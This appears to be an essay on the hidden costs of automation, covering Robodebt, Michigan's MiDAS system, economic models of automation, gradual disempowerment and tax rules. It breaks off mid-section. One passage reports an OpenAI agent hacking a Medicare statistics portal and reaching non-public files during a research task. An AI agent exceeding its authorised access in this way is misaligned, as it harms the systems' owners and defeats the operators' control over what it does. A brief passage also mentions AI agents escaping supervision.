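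Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular pay, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Robodebt dropped those checks. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference. Anyone who could not produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes for work done years earlier, could then get a second letter demanding money.

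The government had plenty of warning. In 2014, lawyers in one department advised that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected the method about 29 times. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the start of 2017.

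The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It collected an average of roughly A$2,000 from each, too little for most people to hire a lawyer over. In 2021 Justice Murphy doubted that a commercial funder would have backed a joint claim. He thought the case could go ahead only because the law firm Gordon Legal took it on a no-win, no-fee basis.

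The law also limited what people could claim. They had a good case for recovering money the government had no right to, with interest. Compensation for distress was much harder to get. One type of claim required a duty of care that Murphy doubted the government owed them. The other required proof that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that they knew it would probably do harm or did not care whether it would. The documents supporting the second type of claim came out through the Royal Commission, after the court had approved a settlement.

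That first settlement added A$112 million to the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, the added money came to about A$260 each for roughly 394,000 people. Another 202,000 members of the class action got no money and lost their right to sue over the same matters. Murphy thought their claims were weak because their debts were based mostly on payslips and other records they had supplied.

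In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second Robodebt settlement on top of the first. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for working out each person's share, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. After the litigation funder's A$35 million fee, the compensation averages about A$3,500 each.

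Most eligible people can take a fixed sum, either A$1,750 or A$1,000, or ask for an individual assessment. Assessed payments for psychiatric illness are capped at A$50,000 and, under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), require supporting material from a medical practitioner. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the assessed ones to start in mid-2028. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

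The government had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. (AAP gives A$4.7 billion, perhaps because later budgets expanded the scheme.) In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister read out the Royal Commission's estimates of what the scheme had saved and cost by 2023. The figures below add the second settlement to those estimates.

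| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings forecast in 2015, for the whole package | 1,700 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of running the scheme and winding it back | 971 |
| Second settlement, at most | 549 |
| Net public cost | 1,114 |

The A$971 million appears to include the first settlement. SBS reports a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to add both settlements to the A$1.763 billion in cancelled and refunded debts. But the government never had a right to those debts, so giving them up is not really a cost.

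Some losses will never be repaid. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they received debt notices. It did not try to measure the wider costs to society. At least 300,000 of the 433,000 people did not register for the second settlement, so they will get no further compensation.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, an automated system that cost about $50 million, in October 2013. The agency laid off many of its staff. For nearly two years it used the system to accuse people of fraud, on claims dating back to 2007. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later admitted fining people automatically, without having a person double-check the findings. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds. In about a year, the agency's fund for penalties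 and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million.

When the state first reviewed the cases, it found an error rate of 93% among fraud findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) gives the same rate without separating the findings that a person had reviewed. At that point the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still counting. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

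Redress took nearly nine years. The state settled a federal lawsuit in 2017 and agreed to review cases. In a separate suit, filed in 2015, it argued that the victims were not entitled to compensation, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Divided equally among 40,000 people, this would be $500 each before legal fees.

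The settlement covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, according to Michigan Public (2022) and the AI Incident Database. By then MiDAS had been running for 17 months. People who lost wages or tax refunds in that time got nothing from the settlement, though some may have been repaid after the earlier review.

Michigan wanted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. Those aims are harder to compare with the final cost than Australia's forecast is. The system and the settlement together cost about $70 million, plus the staff time spent re-examining years of cases. Not all of that was wasted, since MiDAS also processed ordinary claims. The state had to give back some of the $69 million in the penalty fund, though the fund may have looked like a return on the purchase.

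### How often people would have been wrong

Officials also made mistakes before automation, and most of the people they harmed probably never got compensation either. The fair test is whether automation adds to the harm. Let *n* be the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrong and *ℓ* the average loss that nobody repays. With *A* for the automated system and *H* for people, the added harm is

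$$n_A e_A \ell_A - n_H e_H \ell_H.$$

An automated system can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers and still do more harm if its mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose the disability office's reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of 40,000 claims a year and its system wrongly refuses 2%. Automation then reduces wrong refusals from 1,200 to 800. But if reviewers could often correct a mistake over the phone, the average loss from a wrong refusal might be £1,000 with reviewers and £2,000 with the system. The total harm would then rise from £1.2 million to £1.6 million a year.

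Before Australia's government started using averaging to calculate debts, its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Staff make mistakes too, and some of the differences may have been small, but the result was no evidence that averaging was nearly as good.

The number of cases matters as much as the error rate. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*, an article on a law firm's website, says officials made only about 20,000 interventions a year before automation. Robodebt made unlawful claims on about 100,000 people a year. Even if officials had been wrong every time, they would have harmed far fewer people. (Some of the 433,000 did owe something, as later recalculations showed, though not on the basis the government used.)

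The comparison for Michigan lacks a figure for how often investigators wrongly accused people of fraud before 2013. But MiDAS was wrong in 93% of the fraud findings it made without human review, so the investigators would have done worse only if their error rate was even higher.

Both schemes are well known because they failed badly, so their error rates don't represent automation in general. Automation can also make compensation easier to get. Robodebt's victims could sue together because the government used the same unlawful method on all of them. If 433,000 people had each suffered a different official's mistake, they would probably have needed separate cases, and few would have brought one.

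### Displaced workers

A worker who loses a job to automation may get redundancy pay, which typically depends on salary and length of service. It doesn't rise when thousands of others are looking for work at the same time. Each employer adds only slightly to the number of job seekers, and a worker can't claim compensation from any of them for the extra competition for jobs.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026, Universidad Torcuato Di Tella) models this problem by fixing the share of jobs that will eventually be automated, *ī*, and varying only the speed of adoption, *κ*. Adoption starts slowly, accelerates and levels off, so annual job losses peak at *īκ*/4 of the workforce. If a fifth of jobs will eventually be automated and *κ* is 0.4 a year, the peak is 2% of the workforce a year. Doubling the speed raises the peak to 4%, although the total number of jobs lost is the same.

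The number of people out of work, *U*, changes according to

$$\dot U = \Phi - (\rho+\mu)U,$$

where *Φ* is the flow of people losing their jobs, *ρ* is the rate at which the unemployed retrain and find work, and *μ* is the rate at which they give up for good. More people give up when retraining is crowded or when the jobs they could retrain for pay less. Faster adoption therefore leaves more people permanently out of work, even though it automates no more jobs in the end.

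In the model, firms adopt automation faster than is best because they ignore the crowding they cause, the people who never return to work and the lower wages of those already in the jobs that retrained workers enter. Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, so Levy Yeyati recommends investing in retraining and then letting adoption accelerate.

Beraja and Zorzi (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Inefficient Automation*, but the problem they study is that displaced workers often can't borrow. Suppose a project costs workers £100 this year and brings in £120 next year. Shareholders would accept that trade, but a worker who has just lost her job and can't pay the rent might refuse it even if she were sure to receive the whole £120. Firms follow their shareholders' preferences, so they automate too fast. Beraja and Zorzi find that even a government with no concern for inequality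 should slow automation while workers move to new jobs, then stop intervening.

In a simulation of the US economy, the best policy cuts the speed of automation by at least half. The gain is worth about as much as a permanent 4% rise in consumption. Giving each displaced worker $10,000 achieves less, because it does little for people who are still short of money years later. The gain from slowing automation is considerably smaller if workers start with more savings.

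These results come from models and depend on their assumptions. Levy Yeyati assumes that people who give up on work never return, and that speed does not affect the total amount of work automated. The measurements he cites come mostly from trade. In parts of the United States exposed to Chinese imports, employment and wages stayed lower for more than a decade, and many people left work permanently. That makes lasting harm from fast automation plausible but gives little indication of how large it would be. In the Census Bureau survey that ended in February 2026, slightly more firms said AI had increased their employment than said it had reduced it, so the large group of displaced workers these models describe had not appeared by then.

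### Customers and other organisations

Unlike a benefits claimant, a customer can often go to a competitor, but one who has already lost money still has to decide whether claiming it back is worth the effort. Suppose a bank's system wrongly charges 50,000 customers £30 each. If complaining takes two hours, most people will let it go. If one in ten complains, the bank refunds £150,000 and keeps £1.35 million. If the bank then withdraws the system and customers wait longer on the phone, they can't bill the bank for their time. Losing customers may reduce the bank's profits, but customers will leave only if they notice the problem and a competitor does better.

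An automated system can harm organisations that never bought it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during what *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) describes as a health research task. The agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government did not learn of the hack until September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

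The portal's owner had not bought the agent or set it the task, but officials presumably had to find out what it had read, check the other systems and answer questions about the breach. An owner in that position has no contract for the task under which to claim compensation, and it can't claim for a breach it hasn't heard of. Its main loss is also likely to be staff time, which is hard to prove. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the cost may be small here. A similar breach of patients' records could cost far more, and the owner would face the same obstacles to recovering the money.

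Organisations can also bear such costs when a system works as its buyer intended. The Washington State hospitals that hired staff to handle Medicare's new approval process have no contract with the companies doing the reviews. MiDAS also affected people who may never have claimed unemployment benefit. Bridge Michigan reports that a fault in the software may have let some users see the names and Social Security numbers of nearly 1.9 million workers. These workers were at risk because outside companies handled their payroll.

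### Taxpayers and later governments

When a public body operates the system, taxpayers pay even its share of the cost of reversing it. The second Robodebt case concerned the conduct of five senior public servants, and Justice Beach thought it would have been easy to make the government liable for what they did. Government liability protects the victims, who can collect more reliably from a government than from five individuals, but it also means that the compensation comes from public funds. The Royal Commission referred some people for investigation, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that those investigations are complete. Taxpayers still can't recover the A$1.1 billion from the ministers who promised the savings.

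Voters can remove a government, but often too late to affect the purchase. Robodebt's forecast covered the five years from 2015, and the Royal Commission reported in 2023, under a different government. That government's attorney-general later told Parliament that it had been "left to clean up" its opponents' mess (Attorney-General’s Department's *Questions without notice*). The remark was partisan, but the delay was real, and the assessed payments have not yet been made.

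Taxpayers also pay when a private company automates. They fund benefits and retraining for the people it lays off, and they may have to fund an essential service to keep it running if the company fails. The company pays taxes, but its tax bill does not usually depend on how many of its former staff are still looking for work.

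## Why competitors automate even when they see the harm

A company that replaces its staff with software also reduces other companies' sales, because people who lose their wages buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which every firm sees this damage coming and still automates more than is good for its own owners.

### A saving the firm keeps and a loss it shares

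The model has *N* identical firms in one sector. A person does a task for a wage *w*, or AI does it for *c*, so automating the task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The displaced worker recovers a share *η* of the lost wage from a new job, benefits or severance pay. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on what the sector sells. Each automated task therefore costs the sector, in lost sales,

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w.$$

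The firms split the sector's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only *ℓ*/*N* and its rivals lose the rest. Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it. If the firm automates a share *α* of its tasks, the friction costs *kα*²/2, averaged over all of them. If its rivals' shares add up to *β*, the firm's profit per task, compared with a sector that automates nothing, changes by

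$$s\alpha-\frac{k\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\ell\,(\alpha+\beta)}{N}.$$

The rivals' automation costs the firm *ℓβ*/*N*. The firm can't change that amount, so it has no effect on the firm's choice. The firm automates until one more task would add as much friction as it gains in profit. Someone running all *N* firms together would do the same sum with the whole of *ℓ*:

$$\alpha_{\text{firm}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},\qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k}.$$

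Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the sector and have 30% of their lost income replaced. With a wage of 100, *s* is 70 and *ℓ* is 35. If *k* is 100, the results are as follows.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Owners' gain per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
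| 7 | 65% | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

In a market of very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all the owners together. The owners end up no better off than if nobody had automated, because lost sales and friction use up the whole saving. Competition makes the outcome worse here because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss it causes, even though competition usually protects customers from a firm's bad decisions. A firm that understands this does no better, because its most profitable choice is the same whatever its rivals do.

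The factor of two depends on friction. If *k* fell to 35 or less, the gap would close because full automation would be best for the owners jointly as well as separately, though workers would still lose their wages.

The external cost in this model is lost demand, not the difficulty of reversing automation. The model covers a single period, so no firm in it reverses automation, and firms would automate too much even if they could rehire everyone for free.

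### Why only a tax on each task closes the gap

Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they change what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income paid from general revenue raises the sector's sales by the same amount however much a firm automates. A profit tax takes the same percentage of every pound of profit, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. With seven firms, both policies leave automation at 65%.

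Retraining does better, because a worker who finds a good new job keeps spending. If displaced workers recovered 65% of their lost wages instead of 30%, the gap between how much seven firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15. The gap closes completely only if workers recover all their lost wages. Giving workers a share of profits helps only slightly. Even if the seven firms handed over all their profits, the gap would still be 26 points, because workers would spend half of that money outside the seven firms and most of the rest at rivals of the firm that paid them.

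The firms could also agree to automate less. If six of the seven did, they would automate 40% of their tasks, while the seventh stayed at 65% and benefited from the sales the others preserved. Each of the six would then be tempted to break the agreement, and firms can't easily see how much of a rival's work is automated.

A tax on each automated task works because it charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). With seven firms, the tax is 30 per task. The firm already loses 5 per task itself, so it now faces the full loss of 35 and automates 35% of its tasks. The government can return the money, as long as a firm's refund doesn't depend on how much it automates. The government can also demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival would never see.

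Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects that Falk and Tsoukalas define it in their model as a payment that changes nobody's behaviour, then find that it changes nobody's behaviour. He argues that people with a guaranteed income can afford to retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise *η*. This is a fair criticism, and Falk and Tsoukalas caution against reading their result as a verdict on every kind of basic income. But if he is right, a basic income would narrow the gap, as retraining does, and the tax would still be the only policy that closes it. Santens also rejects the comparison with pollution. He thinks the harm comes from making people's income depend on their jobs, so he would tax automation to pay for a dividend and let it proceed as fast as is safe.

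### Whether the lost spending comes back

Many economists and investors doubt that the spending disappears. An essay from the investment firm a16z, reported in Fortune (2026), calls the fear of mass joblessness a version of the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. When a technology makes one thing cheaper, people find new things to want, and other people get paid to supply them. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* accepts that cheaper goods free up money that creates jobs elsewhere, but warns that governments and central banks may act too slowly to prevent short-term trouble.

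In the Layoff Trap model, firms automate too little if displaced workers move into jobs that pay more than their old ones, because *ℓ* becomes negative and each firm ignores a benefit to its rivals. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers who lost their jobs in past upheavals usually earned much less for years afterwards. Their model also includes only money, so it leaves out the gain to customers when prices fall. Almost all American firms surveyed up to February 2026 said AI had not changed their headcount, so nobody has yet observed the trap that the model predicts.

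Lower interest rates could also restore demand. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. The extra saving should push interest rates down until somebody borrows and spends the money. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that in a frictionless economy this would remove the case for their tax. Demand is really lost only if rates cannot fall far enough, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings.

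Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study the first of those conditions. In their model, AI causes a slump if the central bank does nothing and a boom if it keeps everyone employed. They do not predict a slump, but keeping everyone employed is hard. At first it means accepting higher inflation, because real wages have to fall and employers rarely cut pay in cash terms. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. They therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to hire and supports their spending.

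*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) finds that automation can lower long-run consumption even in a model where prices adjust freely. This happens when automation displaces many low-skilled workers, makes existing equipment obsolete and pays its profits to few people. Consumption rises when productivity gains are larger and ownership is wider. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between these outcomes. The comparison is weak evidence about which outcome will occur, because Bayraktar chose several of the model's important values to construct the scenarios.

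*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the closest reply to the Layoff Trap, leads to a different policy. It considers local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can either keep specialists on a fixed payroll or pay by use for AI to do their work. Clients pay more for the specialists' work, so a firm that employs them keeps more of each pound it takes in.

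Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80p of each pound of sales after paying for AI, and has a payroll of 30. Without the team, it keeps 60p and has no payroll, so the team pays for itself if sales exceed 150. Outside clients spend 100 at each firm, and local people, who own and staff the firms, spend half their income at them. If every firm keeps its team, each has sales of 167, and keeping the team is the better choice. If every firm automates, more money leaves the area in AI fees, sales fall to 143, and automating is the better choice. Owners earn about 103 when every firm keeps its team and 86 when every firm automates, but no firm can move the area from one situation to the other alone.

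Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary levy for such a market, which automated firms pay to firms that keep their teams. The levy ends once the teams are back, because each firm then wants to keep its own, so a permanent tax is unnecessary. But recruiting and training new teams costs money. If too few teams are left, the best policy in their model is to let the remaining ones go.

### When outsiders pay to take the work back

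The Layoff Trap leaves out reversal cost, but it takes only a line of algebra to add one. Let *r* be the expected reversal cost of each automated task. The firm bears a share *f*, and people outside the sector bear the rest. The firm then automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *fr*)/*k* of its tasks, while the best share, counting the outsiders' losses along with the owners' profits, is (*s* − *ℓ* − *r*)/*k*. The gap between them has two parts:

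$$\frac{\ell(1-1/N)}{k}+\frac{(1-f)r}{k}.$$

Suppose *r* is 21 and the firm pays a seventh of it, the same share as the disability office.

| | One firm | Seven firms |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 32% | 62% |
| Best share | 14% | 14% |
| Gap due to lost demand | 0 points | 30 points |
| Gap due to reversal cost | 18 points | 18 points |

The second part of the gap doesn't depend on the number of firms, so a monopolist has it too. An agreement among all seven firms, or a tax set only to cover lost demand, would remove the 30 points and leave the 18. The 18 points disappear if the firm has to bear the whole reversal cost or pay a further charge of 18 per task. The disability office has no competitors and no sales to lose, so its entire problem is the reversal cost that claimants bear.

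Competition can still raise the cost of reversing automation. An employer that stops training people keeps all the savings, but the shortage of trained workers it helps create affects every employer, as lost sales do. A firm that pays to maintain its staff's skills also has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and customers may not notice the difference until something fails.

### When many sensible delegations add up

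*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from firms to whole societies, arguing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can do more and more of this work, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if nobody seizes power and each decision to delegate makes sense to whoever approves it.

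Much of the pressure to automate comes from competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that let AI decide. They also expect people and employers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, so those skills may become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them. Governments could fail to correct this, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence the politicians who might restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues write that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible."

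Under the strict standard, a loss is permanent only if every way of reversing it would close. That is a much stronger claim than saying one office would find it expensive to rehire its reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the ways of reversing a loss might close and how these closures might reinforce one another, but they don't show that all of them would close.

Rivalry between states adds to the pressure to automate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list the erosion of control and AI agents that escape supervision among the ways people could lose command of AI. They think voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. But they also advise states to adopt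 AI weapons and to integrate AI carefully into military command, so their strategy would itself require delegating a good deal to AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism, argues that people would still own the companies and the computers. If wages disappeared, all income would go to owners, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. The likely result is that a few people would become very powerful while the rest lost influence, which is bad but different from everyone losing it. The essay estimates that everyone losing influence while AI systems do what their developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't. It also questions whether handing over decisions is a loss, because an AI that reliably serves people's interests might decide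 better than they do.

Defenders of the original argument reply that people can legally own something without controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which almost everyone noticed. A better reply is that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and someone who lives entirely on investments has no wage to fall back on if the state stops. Waiting until the problem becomes visible, as the essay recommends, works only if people can still act on what they see. The disability office, for example, found its wrong refusals in the third year, when its reviewers had gone.

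Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, which is that in gradual scenarios every feedback makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies have unions, elections and protest movements, which have often changed the course of a technology. Commonwealth Bank, for example, withdrew its job cuts after the staff's union disputed the bank's figures. Jedlička doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because a fight over AI could itself be very disruptive and could start before the most capable systems arrive.

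The claim that cautious firms must lose also needs better evidence. In the basic Layoff Trap model, a firm that holds back gives up the cost saving but keeps its market share. It loses customers only if AI also produces more or better work. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the firm with specialists earns more whenever business is good. Klarna automated early and then partly reversed course, and fewer than half of the respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey credited AI with any effect on profit. Competition does not yet force every firm to delegate as fast as its boldest rival, though the pressure is probably strongest where the product is standard and customers choose on price, and it may well grow as the systems improve.

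### Restraint among AI laboratories

The companies that build the most capable AI say they are under this kind of pressure, and in autumn 2026 some tried to resist it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and make the model safer. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is roughly the effect one would expect from the model of competition when a single competitor holds back, although the effect may also be small partly because Anthropic decided to continue smaller-scale research.

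On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The seven firms could not keep an agreement partly because none could see what the others were doing, a problem such a measure would address. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem together.

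Any such agreement may also be illegal. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful deal between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

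The subscribers' suspicion has some basis. In the Layoff Trap, the joint optimum is defined as the level of automation that earns the firms the most money, and competitors who jointly hold back for that purpose are a cartel. The laboratories say they would hold back to protect everyone else. A court can't easily tell the two motives apart, but it wouldn't need to if a legal limit bound every laboratory.

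An agreement would also leave part of the problem in place. A laboratory that releases a dangerous system puts most of the risk on people who don't own the laboratory. Even without rivals, it would therefore have an incentive to move too fast, as the monopolist with a reversal cost does. Its leaders may care about outsiders and hold back anyway, which has the same effect as raising *f*.

A vendor that cared about workers could also act through its prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask how an AI company with a social mandate should price and deploy its systems. If the company cares about society's overall welfare, it should charge less than the most profitable price, because the benefits of wider access outweigh the harm to displaced workers. If it mainly wants to avoid disrupting jobs, it should charge more at first, especially for systems that replace people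 on low incomes.

In the seven-firm example, a vendor that raised its price from 30 to 60 per task would have the same effect on automation as the tax, and would keep the money. But when several vendors sell similar models and switching is easy, customers move to a vendor that still charges 30.

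## How tax and accounting rules hide the cost of undoing

An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on the price of software that does the same work. This difference can tip a close decision towards automation, whatever it would cost to go back. Under accounting rules, an employer that replaces staff with software records the savings every year but doesn't record the cost of rebuilding the team until it has to pay for it.

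### A dollar of wages and a dollar of software

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the effective US tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%. It put the rate on equipment and software, meaning the share of an investment's return that goes in tax, at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cut. The labour rate combines a payroll tax of 15.3% of salary, income tax of about 10% and an allowance for benefits that workers value at less than they cost. The higher figure also counts the public support people lose when they find work.

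About half of the fall since 2000 came from faster depreciation. A company that buys a machine deducts the cost from its taxable profit, usually over several years. The sooner it deducts the cost, the less the tax costs it in today's money. A permanent rule now lets companies deduct the full cost of eligible property acquired after 19 January 2025 in the first year (IRS, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law cut the marginal effective corporate tax rate from 20.2% to 1.8% on ready-made software and from 10.8% to 3.3% on equipment.

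People disagree about whether the new rule, which lets companies deduct a machine's full price in the first year, favours machines over workers. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that employers have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, so the rule only treats machines the same way. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares a $500,000 machine, paid for over ten years, with a worker who earns the same amount over the same period. The company deducts the machine's full price in the first year, but deducts the wages only as it pays them. At a 21% tax rate and a 5% discount rate, the deduction for the machine is worth $105,000 today and the deduction for wages about $85,000.

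That advantage depends on paying late. A company that buys the machine with its own cash deducts the money when it spends it, as it does with wages. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate at 7.8% on software financed by shareholders and −23.3%, a subsidy, on software bought with borrowed money, which fits this explanation. So Michel is roughly right about cash purchases, and Wamhoff and colleagues are right about purchases on credit.

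Many operators rent AI by subscription instead and can deduct the fee as they use the service. The table compares the three options for a company that pays cash and has enough profit to use its deductions. It leaves out state taxes.

| | Wages | Software purchase | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit tax saved | $22,607 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
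| Net cost | $85,043 | $79,000 | $79,000 |

The subscription had the same advantage before 2025 because companies could already deduct the fee immediately. The new law could help subscribers only by lowering the vendor's costs, since the vendor's servers count as equipment. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the cost of using business capital by 2.3% on average. Capital is only part of a vendor's costs, so any effect on subscription prices is probably small.

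Even the payroll tax may matter less than the table implies. Michel points out that economists generally think workers bear it through lower pay. If so, the tax does not make people more expensive to hire, because abolishing it would eventually raise wages until employers paid about as much as before.

Taxpayers lose money when a job disappears. An average single American worker cost $79,466 to employ in 2025, according to the OECD, and 30% of that went to the government in income tax and social security contributions. If a $75,000 AI subscription replaces that worker, the employer gains about $4,500 a year, and the government loses almost $24,000 a year until the worker finds a similar job. The government recovers some of that through taxes on the vendor's profits and staff.

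This is close to the reasoning behind the automation tax that Acemoglu and colleagues propose. When a machine is barely cheaper than a worker, automating the task adds little to output but still puts someone out of work. In their model, with a 10.15% tax, firms would automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. They also cite evidence that cheaper equipment can create jobs. In US counties that gained a lot from faster depreciation, employment rose by 2% compared with counties that gained little, and wages did not change.

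A tax of that size would not have stopped the disability office, which replaced reviewers costing £2.5 million a year with a £500,000 system. But tax makes the office's saving look larger than it is. If the office is British, about £810,000 of the £2.5 million probably went back to the government, based on the OECD's rate of 32.4% for an average single worker. While the fifty reviewers are out of work, the £2 million annual saving is therefore worth only about £1.2 million to the government as a whole, before it pays them any benefits.

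### What the proposed taxes would miss

Charging payroll tax on AI would require measuring what an AI system is "paid", which Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider difficult. One of their alternatives is a tax on companies' use of AI models through an API, the connection by which one program uses another. They warn that this could encourage companies to avoid the tax by building their own AI.

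In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for more research on a token tax, which would charge vendors a percentage of what they bill. They would exempt sales between businesses, so the tax would miss most of the AI that companies buy to replace staff. Wamhoff and colleagues discuss a tax on each job that a company replaces, and note that a new company could avoid it by never hiring anyone.

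Other proposals would help workers instead of taxing machines. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* proposes raising the cap on what employers can deduct for training. Sharfuddin's *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* (2025) argues that the tax code makes it easier to invest in machines than in the workers who have to learn to use them.

None of these taxes depends on how hard it would be for an operator to return to working without automation. Two offices with the same AI bill would owe the same tax on tokens, even if one had kept thirty practised reviewers and the other had kept none. Tax also does little to discourage employers from keeping staff in practice. An employer can deduct the wages of staff practising a job they already know, and the Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate on skills specific to one firm at 1.8%, the same as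 on software. Employers that let their staff lose these skills must usually have reasons other than tax.

### One project in the accounts

Suppose the disability office follows international accounting standards. It spends its £1 million start-up budget on redundancy pay (£600,000), training and converting data (£150,000), and its own software to connect the new system to payments (£250,000). Its accounts look like this, in millions of pounds.

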